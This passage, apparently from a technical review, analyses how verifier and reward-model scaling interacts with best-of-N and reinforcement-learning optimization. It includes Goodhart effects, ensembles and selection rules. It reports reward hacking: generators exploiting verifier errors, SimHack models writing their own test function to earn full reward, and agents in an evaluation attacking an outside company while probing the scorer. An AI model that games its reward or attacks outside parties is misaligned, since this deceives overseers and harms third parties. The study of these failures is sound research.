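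As N grows without limit, the only part of the curve that affects accuracy is the slope at its bottom-left corner. This result explains the limit on accuracy that Gupta and Joshi describe. If the slope is 1, accuracy is no better than that of a single draw, and if the slope is 0, accuracy falls to zero.

At N = 2, by contrast, accuracy depends only on π and the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one. In the model with ε = 0.001, this probability is 99.9%. Accuracy still goes to zero as N grows, because the curve begins with a short flat segment where the verifier accepts only fooling solutions.

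This is why results at small N need not predict results at large N. How a verifier scores one-in-a-million solutions barely affects best-of-1,000 but can decide the result of best-of-10-million. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a verifier's accuracy approaches a limit below 100% as N grows, then for any N already tested, other verifiers match its results as closely as desired, including one whose accuracy approaches zero and one whose accuracy approaches 100%. If the ROC curve is known to be concave, accuracy cannot fall as N grows, but it could still either plateau or approach 100%.

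The same study also compared Qwen3 verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, using solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter generator. On GSM8K, the two verifiers gave the same accuracy with few samples and differed only with more. A developer who tested with only a few samples would have seen no benefit from the larger verifier.

The result is compatible with both hypotheses. Two best-of-N curves with the same α and different β also start together and separate later, although their rescaled shapes are identical. Dorner and colleagues used ordinary language models as verifiers, prompting them to score solutions from 0 to 10 and averaging five scores per solution. Such coarse scores create ties at the top, which best-of-N breaks at random. With enough samples, accuracy must then level off at the share of top-scoring solutions that are correct, even if it would have kept falling with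 finer scores.

For individual problems, the formula matched the measured accuracy closely. But the researchers estimated each ROC curve from the same 1,000 solutions that they used to simulate best-of-N, so the match is stronger evidence that the mathematics is correct than that the formula can predict accuracy on new solutions.

### Tails and separation

Suppose each correct solution scores 1 plus a random error, and each wrong solution scores 0 plus an error from the same distribution. What happens at large N then depends on the shape of the error distribution's tail, meaning its extreme upper end. The table again assumes that 5% of solutions are correct, and includes the fooling-solution model for comparison.

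| Errors | Correct solutions' advantage at the highest scores | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Grows without limit | Rises towards 100% |
| Exponential, with an average of 1/3 | 20 times as likely | Levels off at 51% |
| Heavy-tailed | None | Rises, then falls back to 5% |
| Fooling solutions | Only wrong solutions occur | Rises, then falls to zero |

Reducing the size of the errors helps in each of the first three rows. It speeds up the rise with normal errors, raises the plateau with exponential ones and postpones the fall with heavy-tailed ones. But it doesn't move a verifier from one row to another, which would require a change in which solutions receive the highest scores.

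If the verifier's scores for correct and wrong solutions follow normal distributions with different standard deviations, the ratio of the standard deviations determines whether accuracy eventually falls, and the difference in means mostly determines when. In Yano and colleagues' formula, doubling the difference in means moves the crossover discussed earlier from about N = 260 to about 4.5 billion samples, while making the standard deviations equal removes it. The accuracy of these two verifiers has different limits as N grows, but no feasible best-of-N test could distinguish them.

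When Huang and colleagues used their smallest reward model to select answers, accuracy at N = 8,192 was usually lower than that of a single answer. Errors independent of correctness could only have brought accuracy back to the single-answer level. Unless sampling error explains the drop, the model must have given some kinds of wrong answer higher scores than correct ones.

Heavy tails also create a problem for training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can have an extremely high average reward while staying extremely close to the original model in KL divergence. If the tail comes from errors in the reward, the model's answers may be no better than before.

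If the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t³, errors above one million occur once in 10¹⁸ answers. A model that produced them once in 100,000 answers would raise its average reward by about 15, but its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its answers would be unchanged. With normal errors of the same variance, the same rise would require a KL divergence of 150 nats. A limit on KL divergence therefore offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors.

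Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, quality instead grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty.

One study looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were approximately normal for 16,000 texts from a chat model, but ambiguous for 30,000 random strings. The study also searched for strings that the larger model would score highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.03, whereas heavy tails would allow a large gain with little divergence. These tests measured the scores rather than the errors in them, and even a directed search covers a tiny part of the possible strings.

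A verifier that outputs a probability cannot have heavy-tailed scores, since they all lie between 0 and 1. This prevents the runaway average reward in training but doesn't protect best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of the scores. Converting unbounded scores into probabilities preserves their ranking, so best-of-N would select the same solutions.

### Regressional and extremal effects

Gao and colleagues explain their curves with a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides Goodhart effects into four types.

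Two of the types match how Gao and colleagues interpret α and β. The effect is regressional when noise makes the gold reward lag behind the proxy score, and its size is the amount by which the proxy score's slope against d exceeds α. The effect is extremal when answers unlike the training data make the gold reward fall, and Gao and colleagues expect this effect to account for most of β.

Causal effects involve features that accompany quality without producing it. For example, well-informed answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it more informed. Gao and colleagues expect these effects to look like regressional effects in their data. In an adversarial effect, the generator actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warn that their scaling laws may break down once models can. A long, smooth rise followed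 by a sudden fall would be a change of shape that neither formula can represent.

α and β are not as cleanly separated as they seem, because heavy-tailed noise can also make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the declines they observed could come from noise that violates their assumptions. A true reward measured clearly below its starting level would favour the extremal explanation, because independent noise cannot push it that low.

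Kwa and colleagues also favour an explanation in which errors depend on quality. They found light tails in the reward models they tested, and light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. They suggest that answers selected for large errors tend to have features that make them worse, but note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

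Their paper shows by example that quality can be limited when the size of the errors depends on it, even if errors are light-tailed and average zero at every quality level. True quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact except for answers with quality between −1 and 1, where it is noisy. Under strong selection, nearly all the highest scores belong to these middling answers with large errors, so the average quality of the selected answers approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection still favours the best of the middling answers.) A verifier that judged middling answers as precisely as excellent ones would remove this limit, even if its average error hardly changed.

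### Selection rules that avoid the fall

When accuracy declines under best-of-N, it is partly because the method always chooses the highest-scoring solution. In the model with ε = 0.001, suppose the system instead returns the first solution that scores at least as high as a typical correct one. It draws about 20 solutions on average, and its accuracy is 0.05/0.051, or 98%, whereas best-of-N peaks at 91% with 77 samples.

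Lu and colleagues analysed this method, which is known as rejection sampling. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. But raising the cut-off brings back the original problem. In the example, a cut-off above the scores of correct solutions accepts only incorrect ones that fool the verifier. As the cut-off rises, rejection sampling approaches the same final accuracy as best-of-N.

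The same limit may apply to reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on whether a solution's verifier score passes a cut-off, the ideal generator approaches rejection sampling as the KL penalty goes to zero. Real training can do worse because it can change the proportions of correct and wrong solutions among those the verifier accepts.

Huang and colleagues designed a rule called InferenceTimePessimism that limits how strongly a high score can favour a solution. The rule has a setting η, which controls how cautious it is, and works in two stages:

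- It draws N solutions and finds a baseline λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/η) is 1. This quantity is each solution's weight.
- It draws new solutions, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. If it accepts none of N, it returns one more random draw.

With best-of-N, a solution can become up to N times as likely as in a single draw, so a larger search always increases the influence of rare errors. Under the pessimistic rule, η limits this increase, and increasing N only improves the approximation.

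In the same example, let fooling solutions score 1, correct ones 0.9 and all others 0. With η = 0.02, the baseline is about 0.51. Correct solutions become 19.5 times as likely and fooling ones 24.5 times, so the system returns a correct solution 97.5% of the time, even as N grows. With η below 0.0001, however, it would return only fooling solutions. The rule avoids the fall only if η is large enough for the verifier's errors, and the developer may not know what those errors are.

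The pessimistic rule has a similar advantage in the mathematical guarantees. Let ε now stand for the verifier's typical error on ordinary answers. In Huang and colleagues' worst case, best-of-N has a loss of roughly ε^(2/3) even with the best N. With a suitable η, the pessimistic rule has a loss of only roughly ε, which no rule can improve on except by a constant factor. If a larger verifier made errors one eighth as large, the worst-case loss would fall to a quarter of its previous value under best-of-N with the best N, and to an eighth under the pessimistic rule.

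In a test on GSM8K with the same reward model, accuracy declined with N under best-of-N but not under the pessimistic rule. As with weighted voting, changing the selection rule alone changed the shape of the curve.

### An experiment to separate the two hypotheses

The test suggested earlier for outcome verifiers, which uses the same training data and the same candidates for every verifier size, could also show whether scale postpones the decline or changes its shape. It would need at least four verifier sizes and finely graded scores. The generator also has to stay fixed, because *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that a sampling method's shortfall depends on the generator as well as on the verifier's ROC curve.

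The researchers would plot the gain in accuracy over a single draw, rescale each curve by the position and height of its peak, and compare the curves across verifier sizes. If scale only postpones the decline, the rescaled curves should coincide within their margins of error, and γ should stay constant. If larger verifiers eliminate overrated solutions, the rescaled curves should fall more slowly, as in the fooling-solution model, or the decline should disappear on a growing share of problems.

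They should do this for each problem separately before averaging. If a larger verifier doubles the KL divergence at the peak on easy problems and leaves hard ones unchanged, the shape of the average curve changes even though the verifier has only stretched the individual curves.

The pool also has to be large enough to show the decline. If a pool of 20,000 solutions to one problem contains no fooling solution, we can be 95% confident that the fooling rate is below 0.015%. At that rate, accuracy could still lose 5% of its value by N = 342 and half by about N = 4,600. A pool with no fooling solutions is therefore weak evidence about accuracy when N is close to the pool's size, although results from many problems together would narrow the uncertainty about the average.

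One way to reach rarer errors is to train a second generator against the verifier and add its solutions to the pool. Each added solution would need a weight equal to its probability under the original generator divided by its probability under the trained one. With these weights, the pool could be used to estimate how often the original generator produces such solutions without sampling from it until they appear. The estimate becomes unreliable if a few solutions have most of the total weight.

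Some data for a pilot study already exist. The code repository for the ROC study, *roc n reroll*, includes 10,000 solutions to each of two GSM8K questions, scored by Qwen3 verifiers of five sizes from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Two questions are enough to try out the method but not to establish a trend. Aouad and colleagues have scores for 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, from proxies of three sizes trained on different numbers of comparisons. Rescaling the curves from these scores would test whether more training data stretches the decline in gold reward or changes its shape.

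## Can verifier scaling keep up with stronger optimization?

The theory suggests that verifier scaling can keep up with stronger best-of-N optimization, but each tenfold increase in search size requires at least ten times as many training comparisons and improves the result by less than the last. This ratio does not carry over to reinforcement learning, where labels on the generator's current outputs probably help more than additional labels of the original kind. Neither corrects errors that recur across the labels.

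### What more comparisons buy under best-of-N

Aouad and colleagues recommend that developers limit the KL divergence from the original generator to a budget that grows like ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. They base this on their upper bound on the gain in gold reward, which stops rising once the KL divergence exceeds ln(1 + 2pM). A smaller budget forgoes some of the possible gain, and a larger one adds only a risk of overoptimization.

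Doubling M adds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, to this budget. Under best-of-N, doubling N also uses about 0.7 nats, so the usable N grows in proportion to M.

The gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable grows more slowly. Their construction ranks only about √(2M) answers, so by that standard the budget grows as ½ ln M and the usable N as √M.

| Increase in comparisons | Extra nats, upper bound | Increase in N | Extra nats, achievable gain | Increase in N |
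|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.7 | 2 times | 0.35 | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 10 times | 1.2 | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 100 times | 2.3 | 10 times |

A developer can't use these rates to choose a starting N. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the upper bound gives a budget of 8.7 nats, or N of about 16,000, while the achievable gain gives 2.0 nats, or N = 20. Nobody also knows p for a real dataset, and Aouad and colleagues treat it as a stylized measure of how well comparisons generalize across prompts.

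Keeping up also brings diminishing gains as the search grows. In the same example, using ten times as many comparisons and a search ten times larger raises the upper bound on the gain by about 12%, from 4.2 to 4.7 standard deviations of gold reward.

A simplified theory prescribes these rates, which have not been measured as a law for verifiers. Testing them would mean checking whether the N at the peak doubles when M doubles.

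### Why the rate does not apply to reinforcement learning

In Gao and colleagues' training runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the KL budget were the same as for best-of-N, raising it from 8.7 to 9.4 nats would allow only about 4% more steps, whereas under best-of-N it allows twice as many samples.

But a KL budget set for best-of-N does not apply to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so a developer who stopped training at the best-of-N budget might stop much too early. The developer could also stop too late, because a very small but well-targeted change to a model can alter its behaviour substantially. For both reasons, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. The theory's data limit still caps the gain, but a developer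 can't use it to decide when to stop training.

The proxy score might be a better scale for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score, the two methods' curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher. But they could not find a formula that predicted the proxy scores well, so this scale cannot yet be used to convert an amount of optimization by one method into an equivalent amount by the other.

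Adding a KL penalty did not let the generator move further before overoptimization began, either. At every penalty strength, the gold reward depended only on how far the generator had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Does a stronger generator reach the peak sooner?

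Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable generator exploits a verifier's errors faster, using generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and a 12-million-parameter reward model. Both generators had almost the same KL divergence at peak gold reward and almost the same gap between proxy score and gold reward. The larger generator started from a higher gold reward and gained less. Results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model were similar.

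They suggest that a larger generator may model the human-written answers it learned from more accurately, without putting more pressure on the reward model. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both generators are small by current standards.

Newer evidence is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues found that overoptimization did not clearly begin earlier as their generators grew from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. But Zhou and colleagues found that nearly all verifiers missed more errors when the generator was stronger. They measured verdicts on fixed solutions, so their result doesn't show when accuracy peaks.

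The earlier model of solutions that fool the verifier can connect the two kinds of result. The table compares a weak generator with a strong one, first when both produce the same share of these solutions and then when the strong one produces five times the weak one's share.

| Generator | Correct solutions | Fooling solutions | N at the peak | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy at N = 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
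| Weak | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 77 | 91% | 91% |
| Strong | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 99% | 93% |
| Strong, with subtler errors | 50% | 1 in 200 | 7 | 96% | 68% |

The strong generator's accuracy peaks at far fewer samples, even if its errors are no harder to spot, because a few samples almost always include a correct solution. Making the errors subtler barely moves the peak, but it lowers accuracy much further if the system keeps drawing 77 samples. A developer who upgrades the generator without changing the number of samples or the verifier could therefore lose accuracy. The finding that generator size doesn't move the peak is about gold reward and may not hold for accuracy.

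### Labelling what the generator writes now

A developer can also label the generator's latest outputs and retrain the verifier on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that k rounds of reinforcement learning and retraining add βd·ln k to the gold reward at a total distance d, if α and β stay constant and the distances add up. The extra rounds reduce only the loss described by β, so ordinary noise in the reward model's scores, which lowers α, reduces the gold reward as much as before. Under these assumptions, doubling the number of rounds also doubles the peak gold reward, a pattern that cannot continue for long.

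The data limit in Aouad and colleagues' theory doesn't rule out a large benefit from fresh labels. Their proof assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without any information about the rewards. Fresh labels violate that assumption because the generator's current answers depend on what the reward model has learned. They leave this kind of data collection to future work.

In the experiments described earlier, retraining on solutions that had fooled previous verifiers delayed exploitation. The harder practical problem is getting labels once people struggle to find the generator's mistakes. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) addressed this problem for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check.

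Shao and colleagues' verifier reads a proof, lists its flaws and scores it 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps or 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians scored the first training proofs. The verifier could have earned full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but listing flaws that weren't there, so the researchers trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores were no less accurate.

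They trained a generator against this verifier. As the generator improved, it wrote flawed proofs that the verifier could miss in a single reading. To label these, the researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof:

- If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score reported flaws that the meta-verifier confirmed, the proof received that score.
- If no analysis found a confirmed flaw, the proof received a 1.
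- They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements. Because the supply of labels then depends on computation instead of experts' time, it is much easier to expand as the generator improves.

Repeated checking works well only for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses have only a 4% chance of all missing it. If the chance of finding it is 1%, the chance that all 64 miss it rises to 53%. A flaw that the verifier never detects always gets through. The flawed proof then enters the training data as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept others like it.

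A very large search provides the best evidence that such flaws were not common. For each competition problem, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In every later iteration, it took the 64 highest-scoring proofs and wrote eight revisions of each, using the flaws that the verifier had reported. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 iterations, which produced about 8,000 revised proofs. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs and accepted complete solutions to five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. When the system did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

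This is encouraging for heavy optimization against a learned verifier, but it covers few problems and doesn't show when overoptimization begins. Shao and colleagues did not hold the verifier fixed while increasing the search, and their search revised proofs to repair known flaws, which differs from drawing more proofs at random. The same model also wrote and checked the proofs. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that similarity between prover and verifier makes the verifier easier to exploit, although the mathematicians' grades show little sign of exploitation here.

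### Several verifiers instead of a larger one

The same computation could go into an ensemble, a group of verifiers whose scores a system combines. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The five models were trained on the same data but differed in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

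An ensemble of five reward models can combine its scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty that grows with disagreement. In tests with 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 samples (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats), neither the lowest score nor the penalized average led to overoptimization. The plain average led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, because one very high score can outweigh four sensible ones. Ensembles also improved the final gold reward over a typical single model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

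Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times stronger, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped with larger reward models or more data, so a developer can combine all three. The benefit levelled off at four or five members. The researchers argue that an ensemble takes less compute to train than a larger reward model because fine-tuning several copies of an existing model avoids pretraining a bigger one.

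Those results depend on the verifiers making different mistakes. Suppose each of five verifiers independently overrates one wrong solution in 100. If the system uses the lowest score, a wrong solution gets a high score only when all five overrate it, which happens once in 10 billion. But if all five overrate one wrong solution in 1,000 for the same reason, adding more verifiers that share the flaw cannot bring the rate below one in 1,000.

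In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found many such shared mistakes in reward models trained on human data. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times for every task. The 25 reward models for each size and task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them selected the best answer, reward models from other pretraining runs rated that answer much lower than reward models from the same run did. This gap did not disappear with scale. At every size, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time on summaries and dialogue.

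Ensembles with separately pretrained members worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, but they required far more compute. They still did not eliminate exploitation, because all the members had learned the same preferences from the data. Generators trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

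The two studies differ, possibly because Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, while human comparisons contain systematic errors.

Later designs mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a reward model with one shared network and three scoring layers, which reduced overoptimization compared with an ordinary reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that include averaging the weights of several reward models and routing each answer to specialized parts of one network. Sharing most of a network saves computation, but the members still have the same pretraining, which made members' errors similar in the 2023 experiments.

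### Predicting the onset before training

A developer who could predict the onset would only need a verifier that holds up until the end of the planned training run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset for reinforcement learning on programming problems. They defined it as the first step at which at least half of the generator's solutions exploited a loophole. In most runs, the loophole let the generator earn full reward by writing its own test function and passing it.

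For each problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities that the generator solves it, exploits the loophole, or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws outcomes from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities by amounts learned from real runs. Exploiting the loophole on one problem can therefore make the generator more likely to exploit it on others.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter generator, then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter generator under eight training plans. The plans varied the order of the problems, the number of solutions per problem and the learning rate. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when the median was estimated from five real runs of the same plan. Both averages include one plan with an error of exactly zero, probably because none of its runs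 reached the threshold and all were assigned the last step as their onset. Without that plan, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

A generator that exploited the loophole more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. Drawing more solutions per problem tended to make the onset earlier. Four problem orders chosen using the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders.

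The scorer in these experiments was a set of flawed tests, not a learned verifier, and Deng and colleagues did not vary its quality or any training data for it. Their results still matter for studies of verifier size. If the order of the problems alone can nearly double the time to onset, a fair comparison of two verifiers requires the same training plan for both. It also requires repeated runs, since even the median of five runs was an unreliable estimate.

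To apply the method to a learned verifier, researchers would need an independent way to recognize exploitation in the reference runs, such as the full set of hidden tests used in the programming experiments. The simulator would also miss an earlier peak in accuracy, because accuracy can start to fall long before half of the solutions are exploits.

### Where the trends may fail

All these estimates of how much verifier scaling offsets stronger optimization assume that the generator finds the verifier's errors by chance or through gradual training. The trends may break, perhaps abruptly, once a model deliberately manipulates the verifier, as Gao and colleagues warned of their own scaling laws.

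AI agents attacked an outside company during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, though that scorer was not a learned verifier.

A generator with a good enough model of a learned verifier could directly raise the share of its solutions that fool the verifier. Suppose the strong generator in the earlier example still writes correct solutions half the time but fools the verifier with one solution in 10 instead of one in 200. Accuracy would peak at 67% with three samples, compared with 96% with seven. Lowering the fooling rate again would take training data that included such solutions, and more labels on the original generator's outputs would add few of them.
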